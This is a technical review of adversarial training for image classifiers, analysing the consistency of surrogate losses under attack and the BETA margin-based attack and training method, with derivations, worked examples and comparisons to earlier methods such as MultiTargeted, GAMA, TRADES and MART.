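The left side is the lowest expected loss at an input whose labels are evenly split. The condition therefore requires that some nonzero score for either label give a lower expected loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can't meet it, because the average of a convex function at t and −t is never below its value at 0. For the logistic loss, the lowest expected loss is φ(0) = ln 2.

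An example adapted from their proof shows how the failure happens. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each label is a fair coin flip, independent of the input. The attacker's budget is 2, so it can turn any input into any other. The best a classifier can do is predict the same label everywhere and be wrong half the time.

Now consider a classifier with a score of 0.01 at the input 0 and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker moves every example labelled −1 to the input 0 and every example labelled +1 away from it, so the robust error is 100 per cent. The table compares this classifier with two constant ones. The table's last column uses the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, which is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at a score of 1, and is 0 for all higher scores.

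| Score | Robust error | Worst-case logistic loss | Worst-case ρ-margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 everywhere | 50% | 0.693 | 0.995 |
| 1 everywhere | 50% | 0.813 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 at input 0, −0.01 elsewhere | 100% | 0.698 | 1 |

The third classifier has a lower logistic loss than the second, although it makes twice as many mistakes. As the 0.01 shrinks towards zero, the third classifier's logistic loss gets arbitrarily close to the minimum of ln 2, while its robust error stays at 100 per cent. However, it has the highest ρ-margin loss of the classifiers. The ρ-margin loss meets the condition, and Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the surplus robust error never exceeds the surplus ρ-margin loss.

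This doesn't contradict the finding that no continuous loss is consistent for linear classifiers, because the positive result holds only when the classifier can be any function. The ρ-margin loss also has a practical drawback. It is constant for all scores on the wrong side of zero, so misclassified examples give gradient descent no direction, which is the problem surrogates were meant to solve.

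### How common are such failures?

The counterexample is artificial, since the labels are pure noise and the budget covers all the data. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) asked for which data a convex loss fails. An adversarial Bayes classifier is any classifier with the lowest possible robust error, and there may be several. Frank treats two of them as equivalent if every classifier that matches both wherever they agree is also optimal. For data with a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary setting is adversarially consistent exactly when all the optimal classifiers are equivalent.

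Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same spread and are centred on −1 and +1. For any budget below 1, all the optimal classifiers are equivalent and the logistic loss is consistent. Above 1, always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal, but a classifier that switches between them at some threshold is worse, so consistency fails. If the classes instead have the same centre and different spreads, the logistic loss is consistent at every budget.

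Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every budget above zero, however small, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique. No general method is known for checking the condition when inputs have more than one dimension.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* adds convergence rates, including for convex losses. Suppose that even after the strongest attack, one label has a probability of at least 90 per cent at almost every input. For the logistic loss, the paper's linear bound then limits the surplus robust error to 2.7 times the surplus loss.

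Photographs seem closer to these favourable cases than to the coin flips. People can still recognise most CIFAR-10 images after a perturbation of 8/255, which suggests that the classes barely overlap at that budget. If so, some function has a robust error near zero, and minimising the logistic loss would achieve that error given unlimited data, exact attacks and a free choice of functions. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a much higher robust error. The consistency theorems don't explain this gap, because they leave out its more likely causes, which are the limits of the network, inexact attacks and the finite training set.

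### The new objective, and more than two classes

Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of their method to future work. With two classes, the method is inconsistent, because the cross-entropy and margin attackers choose the same perturbation. The new objective therefore equals the old one, and the negative result for convex losses applies to both. Changing the attacker's objective can't fix this, because the inconsistency comes from the defender's convex loss.

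The counterexample also extends to ten classes if we add eight classes that never occur and let their logits fall without limit. Both attackers then flip every example as before, and both objectives approach ln 2, the lowest value either can reach when the labels are evenly split. So neither objective is consistent for all ten-class data.

The guarantee for the favourable case, where some classifier has zero robust error, also holds for both objectives. If we replace that classifier's logits with L for the class it predicts and 0 for the others, both objectives tend to zero as L grows, so the infimum of each is zero. By the chain of bounds, any sequence of classifiers that drives either objective to zero also drives the robust error to zero.

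Much less is known about the cases in between, where several classes overlap under attack. The two objectives can differ there, and one could be consistent for data on which the other is not. Frank and Niles-Weed note that Trillos and colleagues have extended some of the minimax results behind this kind of proof to several classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) instead uses bounds that hold within a restricted family of functions, such as neural networks of a given type. This setting is closer to what people train, but it is still an open question whether the margin attacker gives the defender a better guarantee than the cross-entropy attacker when classes overlap.

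## How does the BETA reformulation work?

In BETA, the attacker maximises the negative margin instead of cross-entropy, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues derive this in four steps from the ideal game on the classification error. The first three steps don't change how many mistakes the attacker can force. Only the last step, which gives the defender a surrogate loss, is an approximation.

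### From the ideal game to nine smooth problems

The derivation starts by writing the ideal game in the leader-and-follower form:

min over θ of E [ 1{ŷ(x + η★) ≠ y} ], where η★ maximises 1{ŷ(x + η) ≠ y} over ‖η‖ ≤ ε

Both players still optimize the same payoff, so this is the same zero-sum game. But the attacker's problem is now written separately from the defender's, so one can replace either problem without changing the other.

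Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the classification error while the defender minimises an upper bound. The negative margin is not actually a lower bound, since it can be 5 when the error is 1. What justifies it is Proposition 1, the paper's main theoretical result:

*Let j★ and η★ be the wrong class and the allowed perturbation that together give the largest negative margin. Then η★ also maximises the classification error. If that margin is positive, the classifier gets x + η★ wrong. Otherwise, no allowed perturbation causes a mistake.*

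The proof has two cases.

- If the largest margin is positive, class j★ has a higher logit than the correct class at x + η★. The classifier therefore doesn't predict y, and the error is 1, the highest value it can take.
- If the largest margin is negative, every wrong class is behind the correct one at every allowed perturbation. The error is 0 throughout, so all perturbations are equally good for the attacker, including η★.

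Nothing here depends on the shape of the classifier, so the result holds for neural networks as well as linear models.

The proposition includes the case where the largest margin is exactly zero, but the proof omits it. In this case, a wrong class's logit can equal the correct class's but never exceed it. If a tie counts as a correct prediction, the second case of the proof still works. However, many programs break ties by returning the class with the lowest number. For example, if the correct class is number 2, one perturbation might make it tie with class 3 and another with class 1. Both perturbations have a margin of zero, but only the tie with class 1 causes a mistake, so an attacker who picks the other perturbation misses it. This doesn't matter in practice because computed logits rarely tie exactly.

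The proposition shows that any perturbation that solves the margin problem also solves the 0-1 problem. The converse doesn't hold, although Robey and colleagues call the two problems equivalent. A perturbation that puts a wrong class ahead by 0.001 already maximises the error, even if another would put it ahead by 3. The attacker's choice between them doesn't matter to a defender who counts mistakes, but it does matter to one who minimises cross-entropy, because the two perturbations give different losses and gradients.

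The third step changes the order of the two maximisations:

max over η of max over j of M_j(x + η) = max over j of max over η of M_j(x + η)

The margins can be arranged in a table with a row for each wrong class and a column for each perturbation. Both sides equal the largest entry in the table, whether one searches by column or by row. Two maxima can always be swapped without changing the result, which isn't always true of a minimum and a maximum. The right side is easier to work with because the margin of a single class is the difference between two logits, so it is as smooth as the network. The largest margin has a kink wherever one wrong class's margin rises above another's. The attacker can therefore solve K − 1 separate problems, one for each wrong class (nine on CIFAR-10), and keep the perturbation that gives the largest margin.

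In the last step the defender's classification error gives way to cross-entropy, for the usual reason that gradient descent needs a slope. The full problem is then

min over θ of E [ CE(f(x + η★_j★), y) ]

where η★_j maximises M_j(x + η) over ‖η‖ ≤ ε for each wrong class j,

and j★ is the wrong class with the largest M_j(x + η★_j).

### Why the game is no longer zero-sum

The attacker still tries to cause mistakes and the defender still tries to avoid them, but the game is no longer zero-sum because they optimise different functions. In a zero-sum game, no move can help both players. Here, the attacker can make such a move on the linear classifier of Appendix D by switching the perturbation from (0, 0.8) to (0.57, 0.57). The largest negative margin rises from −0.2 to 0.13, which is better for the attacker, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.970 to 0.920, which is better by the defender's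 measure.

The two players need separate objectives only if the defender uses a loss that ranks perturbations differently from the margin, as cross-entropy does when there are more than two classes. The multiclass hinge loss is an upper bound on the error, as the defender needs, and it never falls when the largest margin rises, as the attacker needs. Both players can therefore use it, which makes the game zero-sum without weakening the attack. Robey and colleagues' conclusion from their derivation that the two players "must optimize separate objectives" is too strong.

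### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 is the attack, BETA. Given an image x, its label y and a number of steps T, it runs as follows.

1. Start. For each class j, draw a random perturbation η_j from within the budget, keeping every value of the perturbed image between 0 and 1.
2. Gradient step. For each class, compute the gradient of M_j with respect to the input at x + η_j. Pass it to an optimiser, which moves η_j in a direction that raises the margin. Robey and colleagues suggest general-purpose optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop, which adapt the step size for each coordinate to the gradients seen so far.
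3. Projection. Bring each η_j back within the budget and the range of valid images. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until T steps are done.
4. Choice. Find the wrong class j★ whose perturbation has the largest margin, and return η_j★.

The published pseudocode has two small flaws. It loops over all K classes, including the correct one, which a program can skip because its margin over itself is always zero. The starting range and the projection are also written for perturbed images, although η_j is meant to be the perturbation alone. Robey repeats this notation in the thesis.

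In a short example with the classifier from Appendix D, both searches start at zero and take plain gradient steps of size 0.3, ignoring the valid range for images. The gradient of the margin for class 3 is (1, 1), so the perturbation moves to (0.3, 0.3) and then to (0.6, 0.6), which has length 0.85 and is shortened by the projection to (0.57, 0.57). The margin rises from −1 to −0.4 and then to 0.13, so the classifier now misclassifies the input. The search for class 2 mirrors this one and reaches the same margin, so the program can return either result.

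Algorithm 2, BETA-AT, is the standard adversarial training loop with BETA in place of PGD. Each iteration picks a training example at random, runs BETA on it against the current weights, and takes one optimiser step to lower the cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA returns.

However, BETA takes much more computation than PGD. With ten steps in each of its nine searches, it needs 90 gradients with respect to each CIFAR-10 image, while PGD needs 10. Including the gradient for the weights, the totals are 91 and 11, so BETA needs slightly more than eight times as many. A five-step version would still need 45 input gradients per image, and a ten-step version on a data set with 1,000 classes would need 9,990. Running the searches in parallel can save time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

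Robey and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that BETA-AT is "significantly more resource intensive" than PGD. In *A message to the AC*, their draft replies to reviewers, they described the added computation as only "slightly longer epochs", an epoch being one pass through the training set. They also argued there that finding the right formulation comes first, and that the original form of adversarial training was slow too until later work sped it up. That is reasonable, but the computation BETA requires grows with the number of classes, unlike PGD's.

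### What if nobody can find the maximum?

One reviewer objected that Proposition 1 describes an exact maximum, which nobody can compute for a neural network, and asked whether the proposition still holds for approximate solutions.

*A message to the AC* replied that the proposition does not guarantee in general that an attack finds the optimum, and was never meant to. It identifies the right objective, and "has nothing to do with whether one can find these optima in practice". By this account, the 0-1 loss is correct but intractable, cross-entropy is tractable but incorrect, and the margin is both correct and tractable. The drafts add that no popular adversarial training method comes with a proof that its attack finds the global maximum.

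This defence of the proposition is right, but there is a better argument than the one about exact maxima. The largest negative margin is positive at every mistake and negative at every correct prediction, ties aside, so it ranks any mistake above any correct prediction. An attacker can rely on this ranking even when comparing just two imperfect candidates, whereas cross-entropy doesn't guarantee it.

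But the proposition alone can't show that BETA finds more mistakes than PGD, because that also depends on how well each attack maximizes its objective. The proposition extends directly to approximate searches. A search that gets within δ of the largest possible margin finds a mistake whenever that margin is more than δ. With ten classes, an exact cross-entropy attack can miss a mistake only when the largest possible margin is at most 2.20. A margin search that can fall short by more than 2.20 therefore has a weaker guarantee than an exact cross-entropy search, even though cross-entropy is the wrong objective. Nobody knows the shortfall for a real network, so only experiments can settle which attack works better.

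Approximate searches also create a small problem in the final choice, because BETA compares perturbations by the margin of the class each one targeted. Suppose the search for class 3 ends with class 3 behind the correct class by 0.1 but class 5 ahead of it. If the largest targeted margin comes from the search for class 7, which ends with class 7 behind by 0.05 and no other class ahead, BETA returns that perturbation and discards the one that causes a misclassification. With exact searches this couldn't happen, because the search for class 5 would have found a perturbation that puts class 5 at least as far ahead. Comparing perturbations by their largest margin over all the wrong classes fixes the problem and requires no extra work from the network, which already computes all the logits.

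### Using all nine perturbations

BETA-AT computes nine perturbations for each image and trains on one. Robey and colleagues describe a smooth variant, SBETA-AT, that trains on all of them. It finds the nine perturbations in the same way, then minimises a weighted average of their cross-entropies:

L(θ) = Σ λ_j · CE(f(x + η_j), y), with λ_j = exp(μM_j) / Σ exp(μM_k)

Both sums run over every class except the correct one, and each class's margin is computed at that class's own perturbation. The constant μ controls how strongly the average favours the largest margin. Suppose three perturbations have margins of 0.5, 0.4 and −2. With μ = 1 their weights are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, and with μ = 10 they are 0.73, 0.27 and nearly 0. As μ grows, SBETA-AT approaches BETA-AT.

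SBETA-AT doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. It still needs 90 input gradients, and it also needs weight gradients at nine perturbed images instead of one. When a reviewer questioned how this would help with more classes, the explanation in the draft replies was that SBETA-AT uses computation that BETA-AT would waste. Robey and colleagues give results for BETA-AT but not for SBETA-AT.

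The derivation of the variant contains an error. Choosing the largest margin is the same as choosing weights λ that maximise Σ λ_j M_j. To make the choice smooth, Robey and colleagues add the entropy of the weights, −Σ λ_j ln λ_j, divided by μ. The maximum then becomes (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μM_j), known as log-sum-exp. They describe this as a lower bound on the largest margin, because entropy is never negative. But adding something that is never negative can only raise the maximum, so log-sum-exp is an upper bound:

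max M_j ≤ (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μM_j) ≤ max M_j + ln(K − 1)/μ

With ten classes, log-sum-exp can exceed the largest margin by as much as 2.20 when μ = 1 and 0.22 when μ = 10. If all nine margins are −1, no perturbation fools the classifier, yet log-sum-exp with μ = 1 is 1.20, so a positive value doesn't prove that the classifier makes a mistake.

The attacker's guarantee holds because each of the nine perturbations still maximises its own margin, so the best of them still satisfies Proposition 1. Robey and colleagues instead base the guarantee on the supposed lower bound. Subtracting ln(K − 1)/μ would turn log-sum-exp into a true lower bound without changing which perturbations maximise it.

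Averaging hurts the defender more, because it can break a bound that holds in BETA-AT with exact searches, where the cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is at least the worst-case error. Suppose one perturbation causes a mistake with a margin of 0.13, while the other eight leave their target classes 1 below the correct class. Suppose also that, at each perturbation, only the correct and target classes have non-negligible probability. With μ = 1, the harmful perturbation gets a weight of 0.28, and the average cross-entropy is 0.44. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.63, although the worst-case error is 1. With K classes, the harmful perturbation has a weight of at least 1/(K − 1) because its margin is the largest. Multiplying by K − 1 therefore restores the bound, but makes it up to nine times looser on CIFAR-10.

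### The term missing from the gradient

BETA-AT updates the weights as if the perturbation were fixed. Standard adversarial training does the same, but with a justification that BETA-AT lacks.

Write D(θ, η) for the defender's loss and η★(θ) for the attacker's reply to the weights θ. If the reply changes smoothly with the weights, the chain rule gives the full gradient:

dD/dθ = ∇_θ D(θ, η★) + (∂η★/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_η D(θ, η★)

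The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the perturbation stays fixed. The second is the effect of the perturbation changing in response to the weights, where ∂η★/∂θ contains the rate at which each entry of the perturbation changes with each weight.

In the zero-sum game, η★ maximises D. If η★ lies inside the budget, D is flat there in every direction. If it lies on the edge, it can shift only along the edge, where D is also flat. The second term is zero in both cases, which is why Danskin's theorem lets the defender ignore the attacker's movement. In BETA-AT, η★ maximises the margin of class j★ instead, so cross-entropy need not be flat there, and the second term, which Algorithm 2 drops, may not be zero.

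The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is the sum of the gradients of the negative margins, weighted by the probabilities p of the wrong classes. The part for class j★ vanishes, since η★ maximises that margin. This leaves

missing term = Σ p_k (∂η★/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_η M_k, with the sum over the wrong classes other than j★

The error therefore comes from the classes that BETA did not choose, and it is small when those classes have low probability. With only two classes, there are no such classes, so the error is zero.

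The classifier of Appendix D illustrates the size of the effect when its third logit is multiplied by a weight w, so that it becomes w·x₁. If w is just above 1, BETA targets class 3. With the perturbation held fixed, the cross-entropy appears to rise at a rate of 0.257 as w increases. The true rate is 0.174, because the attacker turns the perturbation slightly towards x₁ as w grows, which lowers the logit of class 2 and offsets part of the increase. BETA-AT would still move w in the right direction, but it would overestimate the benefit by almost half. Where the missing term, due to the changing perturbation, has the opposite sign to the term BETA-AT computes and is larger in magnitude, an update could raise the loss it is meant to lower.

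The usual ℓ∞ budget makes the problem milder. The attacker often pushes an entry of the perturbation to +8/255 or −8/255, and if the margin still has a nonzero slope in that entry, a tiny change in the weights doesn't move it. Such entries add nothing to the missing term, which comes from entries that stop inside the range. We can't tell from the formula alone how many of those there are. Methods that estimate the term by implicit differentiation exist for other bilevel problems in adversarial training.

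### When several perturbations are equally good

The justification for standard training has a gap of its own. In seminar slides on the paper by Robey and colleagues, Cevher gives Danskin's theorem in full. Let F(θ) be the maximum of Φ(θ, η) over a closed and bounded set of perturbations, and let S★ be the set of all perturbations that reach it. If Φ is smooth enough in θ, then F changes in a direction γ at the rate

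max over η in S★ of ⟨γ, ∇_θ Φ(θ, η)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. If there is only one best perturbation, the gradient there is the gradient of F. If there are several, the rate depends on whichever is worst for the defender.

Mądry and colleagues inferred that a step against the gradient at any loss-maximizing perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) proved that such a step can raise the worst-case loss. Latorre and Cevher worked on both this paper and BETA.

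The slides illustrate the error with the function Φ(x, δ) = xδ, where x is a single weight, not an input, and the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1. The worst case is |x|. At x = 0 every δ gives the same value, so all of them are best replies. If the attacker returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to x is 1, and the defender lowers x. But |x| is smallest at 0, so a step of any size makes the worst case larger.

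This can also happen where improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two weights, and two equally harmful perturbations give the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step along (−1, −2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation but raises it at the second, while a step along (−1, 0) lowers both. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for steps like the latter. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it collects several adversarial examples for an input and finds the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

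Exact ties may be uncommon, but near-ties cause similar problems when steps have finite length. According to the slides, perturbations optimised from different starting points stay well apart, while their losses cluster around a similar value. Even so, Latorre and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training did better than DDi on networks with the usual ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and wrote that current theory could not explain this.

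Inexact searches weaken the theory further. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth networks requires at least one optimal perturbation, and that using the wrong one can produce a zero gradient and stop training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) relies on good empirical results instead, as Mądry and colleagues did, and BETA-AT's shortcut can be defended with the same kind of evidence.

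In BETA-AT, the defender's loss can jump when two perturbations tie for the largest margin. Suppose there are four classes, and two perturbations each put a different wrong class ahead of the correct one by 0.1. Under the first perturbation, the other two wrong classes are behind the correct class by 5, and the cross-entropy is 0.75. Under the second, they are level with the correct class, and the cross-entropy is 1.41. A minute change in the weights can change which perturbation has the larger margin, and the defender's loss then jumps from one value to the other. In the zero-sum game, the worst-case cross-entropy has kinks at ties but never jumps. Gradient descent on the BETA objective can't account for such a jump, because the gradient on each side reflects only the perturbation chosen there.

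## Which parts of the proposal were new?

Most of the ideas in BETA existed before June 2023. Researchers had used margin-based objectives to attack classifiers since at least 2017 and searched separately for an attack targeting each wrong class since 2019. Some training methods had given the attacker and the defender different objectives since 2018. Robey and colleagues added an argument for one combination of these ideas and a training method based on it.

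### The attack

Carlini and Wagner published a well-known margin attack in 2017. They looked for the smallest change that turns an image x into an image x′ which the classifier assigns to a chosen target class t. As the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets it out, the attacker minimises

‖x − x′‖² + c · max(0, max over i ≠ t of f_i(x′) − f_t(x′))

The second term is how far the target class trails the leading class, and is zero once the target leads. The constant c weights this term relative to the size of the change. Gowal and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner listed seven candidate losses, with cross-entropy first and a close variant of the margin loss sixth.

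An attacker with a fixed budget who wants any mistake at all needs a slightly different objective. Three versions look like this:

- Margin loss: max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + η) − f_y(x + η)
- MultiTargeted (2019): f_j(x + η) − f_y(x + η), for one wrong class j at a time
- BETA (2023): M_j(x + η) = f_j(x + η) − f_y(x + η), for one wrong class j at a time

MultiTargeted and BETA maximise the same function, and both can use the Adam optimiser. MultiTargeted can also reduce computation when there are many classes by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. With two targets, it clearly beat an ordinary attack that used the same amount of computation on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues tested.

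With all nine targets and the same number of gradient computations as the ordinary attack, MultiTargeted cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group to 44.05 per cent, compared with 44.51 for the ordinary attack. On a network trained with TRADES, a method described below, the accuracies were 53.07 and 53.70 per cent. The ordinary attack was stronger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it cut accuracy to 88.21 per cent, compared with 88.43 for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the MNIST network being far from linear around each image, so that extra random starts helped more than separate targets.

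When MultiTargeted searches only for mistakes and finds none, it returns the original image, which is enough for testing. BETA instead returns the perturbation with the largest margin, even if that margin is negative, so the defender has a difficult version of every image to train on.

The two attacks differ mainly in the theory behind them. Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted, with one search per wrong class, always finds an optimal perturbation if the classifier is linear and the set of allowed perturbations is convex. Their second theorem requires linearity only within the perturbation budget around the input. In a footnote, Robey and colleagues describe their Proposition 1 as similar in spirit but valid for any classifier.

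That comparison is misleading. The 2019 theorems concern what a gradient search will find, which is why they need linearity. Proposition 1 concerns only the exact maximum, so it does not extend the earlier result to neural networks. Gowal and colleagues write that the advantage of MultiTargeted cannot be proved when the set of reachable logits is non-convex, and that one can construct cases where the ordinary attack does better.

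By the end of 2022 the margin loss was a routine choice. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared it with cross-entropy and a third loss and found it the most reliable on average, though cross-entropy did better on some models.

### Training against a margin attack

One of the paper's reviewers objected that margin-based attacks were not new. The draft replies in *A message to the AC* agree, and say that the new part is using the multi-targeted attack for training. A second reply calls it surprising that researchers spent a decade training against surrogate losses such as cross-entropy when a margin attack was the better choice.

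Work from 2020 undercuts the second reply. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, proposed an attack called GAMA that maximises

max over j ≠ y of p_j(x + η) − p_y(x + η) + λ‖p(x + η) − p(x)‖²

where p stands for the probabilities computed from the logits. The last term rewards any movement away from the network's original output, and helps the search to set off in a useful direction. In a long attack its weight λ shrinks to zero, leaving only the margin. A wrong class has a higher probability than the correct one exactly when it has a higher logit, so Proposition 1 would apply to this margin as well.

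Their main training method, Guided Adversarial Training, does not use the margin. It makes a single gradient step per image, and Sriramanan and colleagues switched the attacker back to cross-entropy in order to have "the same loss for both attack generation and training". They knew that the margin makes a stronger attack, and they also considered cross-entropy the better loss for training a network. Those are the two halves of the case for BETA. Faced with them, they kept the zero-sum form and gave up the margin, whereas Robey and colleagues kept the margin and gave up the zero-sum form. (The split was not quite complete in 2020 either: in every other iteration, the attacker dropped the extra λ term and the defender kept it.)

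TR-GAT, a variant of TRADES, comes much closer to BETA-AT. In alternate iterations, it replaces the usual TRADES perturbations with those from a ten-step GAMA attack. In those iterations the attacker optimises a margin while the defender minimises a different loss, so the setup is effectively a non-zero-sum game, though it was not called one.

The gains were small. On a ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized image network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.75 to 49.62 per cent. On a larger network it rose from 53.18 to 53.32 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell by more than a percentage point. Using GAMA in every iteration helped less than using it in half of them. Sriramanan and colleagues concluded that the shortage of training data, not the strength of the attack, was limiting multi-step adversarial training. This is some evidence against the view that the attacker's loss is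 the main problem with standard training, although they reported only final accuracies for TR-GAT and did not examine robust overfitting. Also, λ stayed constant in their ten-step tests, so the attack was not a pure margin attack.

TR-GAT does not search for each wrong class separately. The narrower reply, that training with a multi-targeted attack was new, therefore survives this comparison.

### Did earlier methods already use two objectives?

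TRADES, the 2019 method of Zhang and colleagues, looks at first like a game with two objectives. The defender minimises

CE(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · L(f(x), f(x + η))

where L measures how much the network's output on the perturbed image disagrees with its output on the original. The attacker maximises only L. But the first term contains no η, so the attacker would choose the same perturbation if asked to maximise the whole sum. TRADES is therefore a zero-sum game with an unusual payoff.

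The payoff is unusual because it does not depend on the label. If the network already gets the clean image wrong, the perturbation that causes the most disagreement may well push it towards the correct class. TRADES therefore also departs from the goal of causing mistakes, though in a different way from cross-entropy, and Proposition 1 covers neither attacker.

Adversarial Logit Pairing, a 2018 method that Zhang and colleagues describe for comparison, gives the attacker and the defender different objectives. The attacker maximises cross-entropy on the perturbed image. The defender minimises a mixture of the cross-entropies on the clean and perturbed images, plus a penalty on the distance between their logits. The attacker's objective omits that penalty, even though the perturbation affects it.

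The same is true of MART, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020. The attacker again maximises cross-entropy, and the defender minimises

−ln p_y(x + η) − ln(1 − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x + η)) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x), p(x + η))

The first term is cross-entropy, and the second penalises the highest-scoring wrong class. The third uses the KL divergence to measure how far the two outputs differ, and it has more weight when the network's confidence on the clean image is low.

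Suppose two perturbations both leave the correct class with a probability of 0.4. The first gives the remaining 0.6 to a single wrong class, so the model makes a mistake. The second splits it evenly between two wrong classes, so the prediction is still correct. The cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases, so MART's attacker ranks them equally. The first two terms of the defender's loss add up to 1.83 for the mistake and 1.27 for the correct prediction. The defender's loss in MART therefore depends on the probability of the leading wrong class, while the attacker's objective does not, which is the reverse of BETA-AT.

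| Method | Attacker maximises | Defender minimises | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CE(f(x + η), y) | CE(f(x + η), y) | yes |
| TRADES | L(f(x), f(x + η)) | CE(f(x), y) + L(f(x), f(x + η))/λ | yes |
| Adversarial Logit Pairing | CE(f(x + η), y) | clean and perturbed CE, plus distance between logits | no |
| MART | CE(f(x + η), y) | CE plus penalties on the leading wrong class and on changed outputs | no |
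| TR-GAT, alternate iterations | margin between probabilities, plus λ term | TRADES loss | no |
| BETA-AT | M_j(x + η), for each wrong class j | CE(f(x + η), y) | no |

Non-zero-sum training was already common practice by 2020, but mostly by accident. Adversarial Logit Pairing and MART improved the defender's loss and kept the usual loss for the attacker. Robey and colleagues instead changed the attacker's loss, and they gave a reason why the two should differ. Their experiments include both TRADES and MART, but they don't mention that MART is not zero-sum.

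### Bilevel training

The bilevel form was not new to adversarial training either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already presented separate objectives as the main advantage of this form in their work on fast training, which came out in 2021 and appeared at a conference in 2022. They also dealt with the part of the gradient that BETA-AT leaves out, which comes from the attacker's reply changing with the weights.

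They did this by simplifying the attacker's problem. Starting from a given perturbation z, the attacker maximises a linear approximation to its objective, minus a quadratic penalty for moving away from z. The solution is one gradient step followed by projection onto the set of allowed perturbations. This makes it easy to work out how the solution depends on the weights, and the defender can add the resulting term to its gradient.

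Robey and colleagues call this formulation "pseudo-bilevel" because the attacker's problem depends on the random starting point z and so changes from one iteration to the next. This objection is mostly about terminology, since for any given z the attacker has a well-defined problem with a single solution, which the defender's gradient takes into account. Their stronger objection is that the linearised problem describes single-step training, while their own formulation starts from the classification error and covers attacks with any number of steps.

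Mianjy and Arora came closer to the argument for BETA in *Robustness guarantees for adversarially trained neural networks*, published at the end of 2023. They too wanted the attacker to maximise a lower bound on the classification error. For two classes, let t be the lead of the correct class over the wrong one. The usual logistic loss is ln(1 + e^−t), and they reflected it about the origin to get

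−ln(1 + e^t)

Both functions fall as t rises, so an exact attacker would pick the same perturbation with either. When the network is confidently right, however, say at t = 5, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.007 and the reflected loss has a slope of −0.993. A gradient attack on the reflected loss therefore gets a strong signal on examples where cross-entropy gives almost none.

This allowed Mianjy and Arora to prove that the attack converges during training, and that training itself converges for two-layer networks on linearly separable data. Robey and colleagues have no comparable guarantee, but their method handles more than two classes.

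Later work has treated the bilevel problem more rigorously. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the kinks in the attacker's best reply. As the weights change, an entry of the perturbation may move until it hits the limit and then stop, and at that point the defender's gradient may not exist. The paper's algorithm, DS-BLO, adds a small random linear term to the attacker's objective. The defender's objective becomes differentiable when averaged over many such terms.

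They prove that DS-BLO gets near a point where a suitable average of the gradients within a radius r has length at most a, in a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/(a⁴r). The proof requires the attacker's problem, written as a minimisation, to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature above some positive minimum everywhere). An attack on a neural network generally does not meet this condition unless one adds a large enough quadratic penalty, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to adversarial training.

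Khanduri and colleagues nevertheless tested it there, with a ResNet-18 and five runs per setting. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column gives the lowest and highest average robust accuracy over three levels of random noise.

| Data and budget | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | DS-BLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.63% | 51.34% | 50.86–51.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 32.31% | 33.39% | 32.29–33.99% |
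| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 27.39% | 28.49% | 28.15–28.83% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 15.33% | 16.68% | 14.93–15.46% |

At its best noise level, DS-BLO scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than TRADES in three of four settings, but at its worst it scored lower in all four. Treating the gradient more carefully seems to add about a point over standard training in most settings, but it does not remove the need for a well-chosen defender's loss.

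### Older games with separate objectives

Outside image classification, the idea that attacker and defender have goals that are not exact opposites goes back at least to 2011, when Brückner and Scheffer modelled spam filtering as a Stackelberg prediction game, in which the filter moves first and the spammer adapts to it. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, recount Brückner and Scheffer's case against zero-sum models. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while the defender wants to sort as many messages as possible correctly. Treating these goals as exact opposites makes the filter too pessimistic.

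Brückner and Scheffer's leader-and-follower problem is mathematically the same as BETA's, but they had a different reason for it. They separated the players' objectives because the players' real goals differ. In BETA the real goals are exactly opposed, and only the objectives used to pursue them are not.

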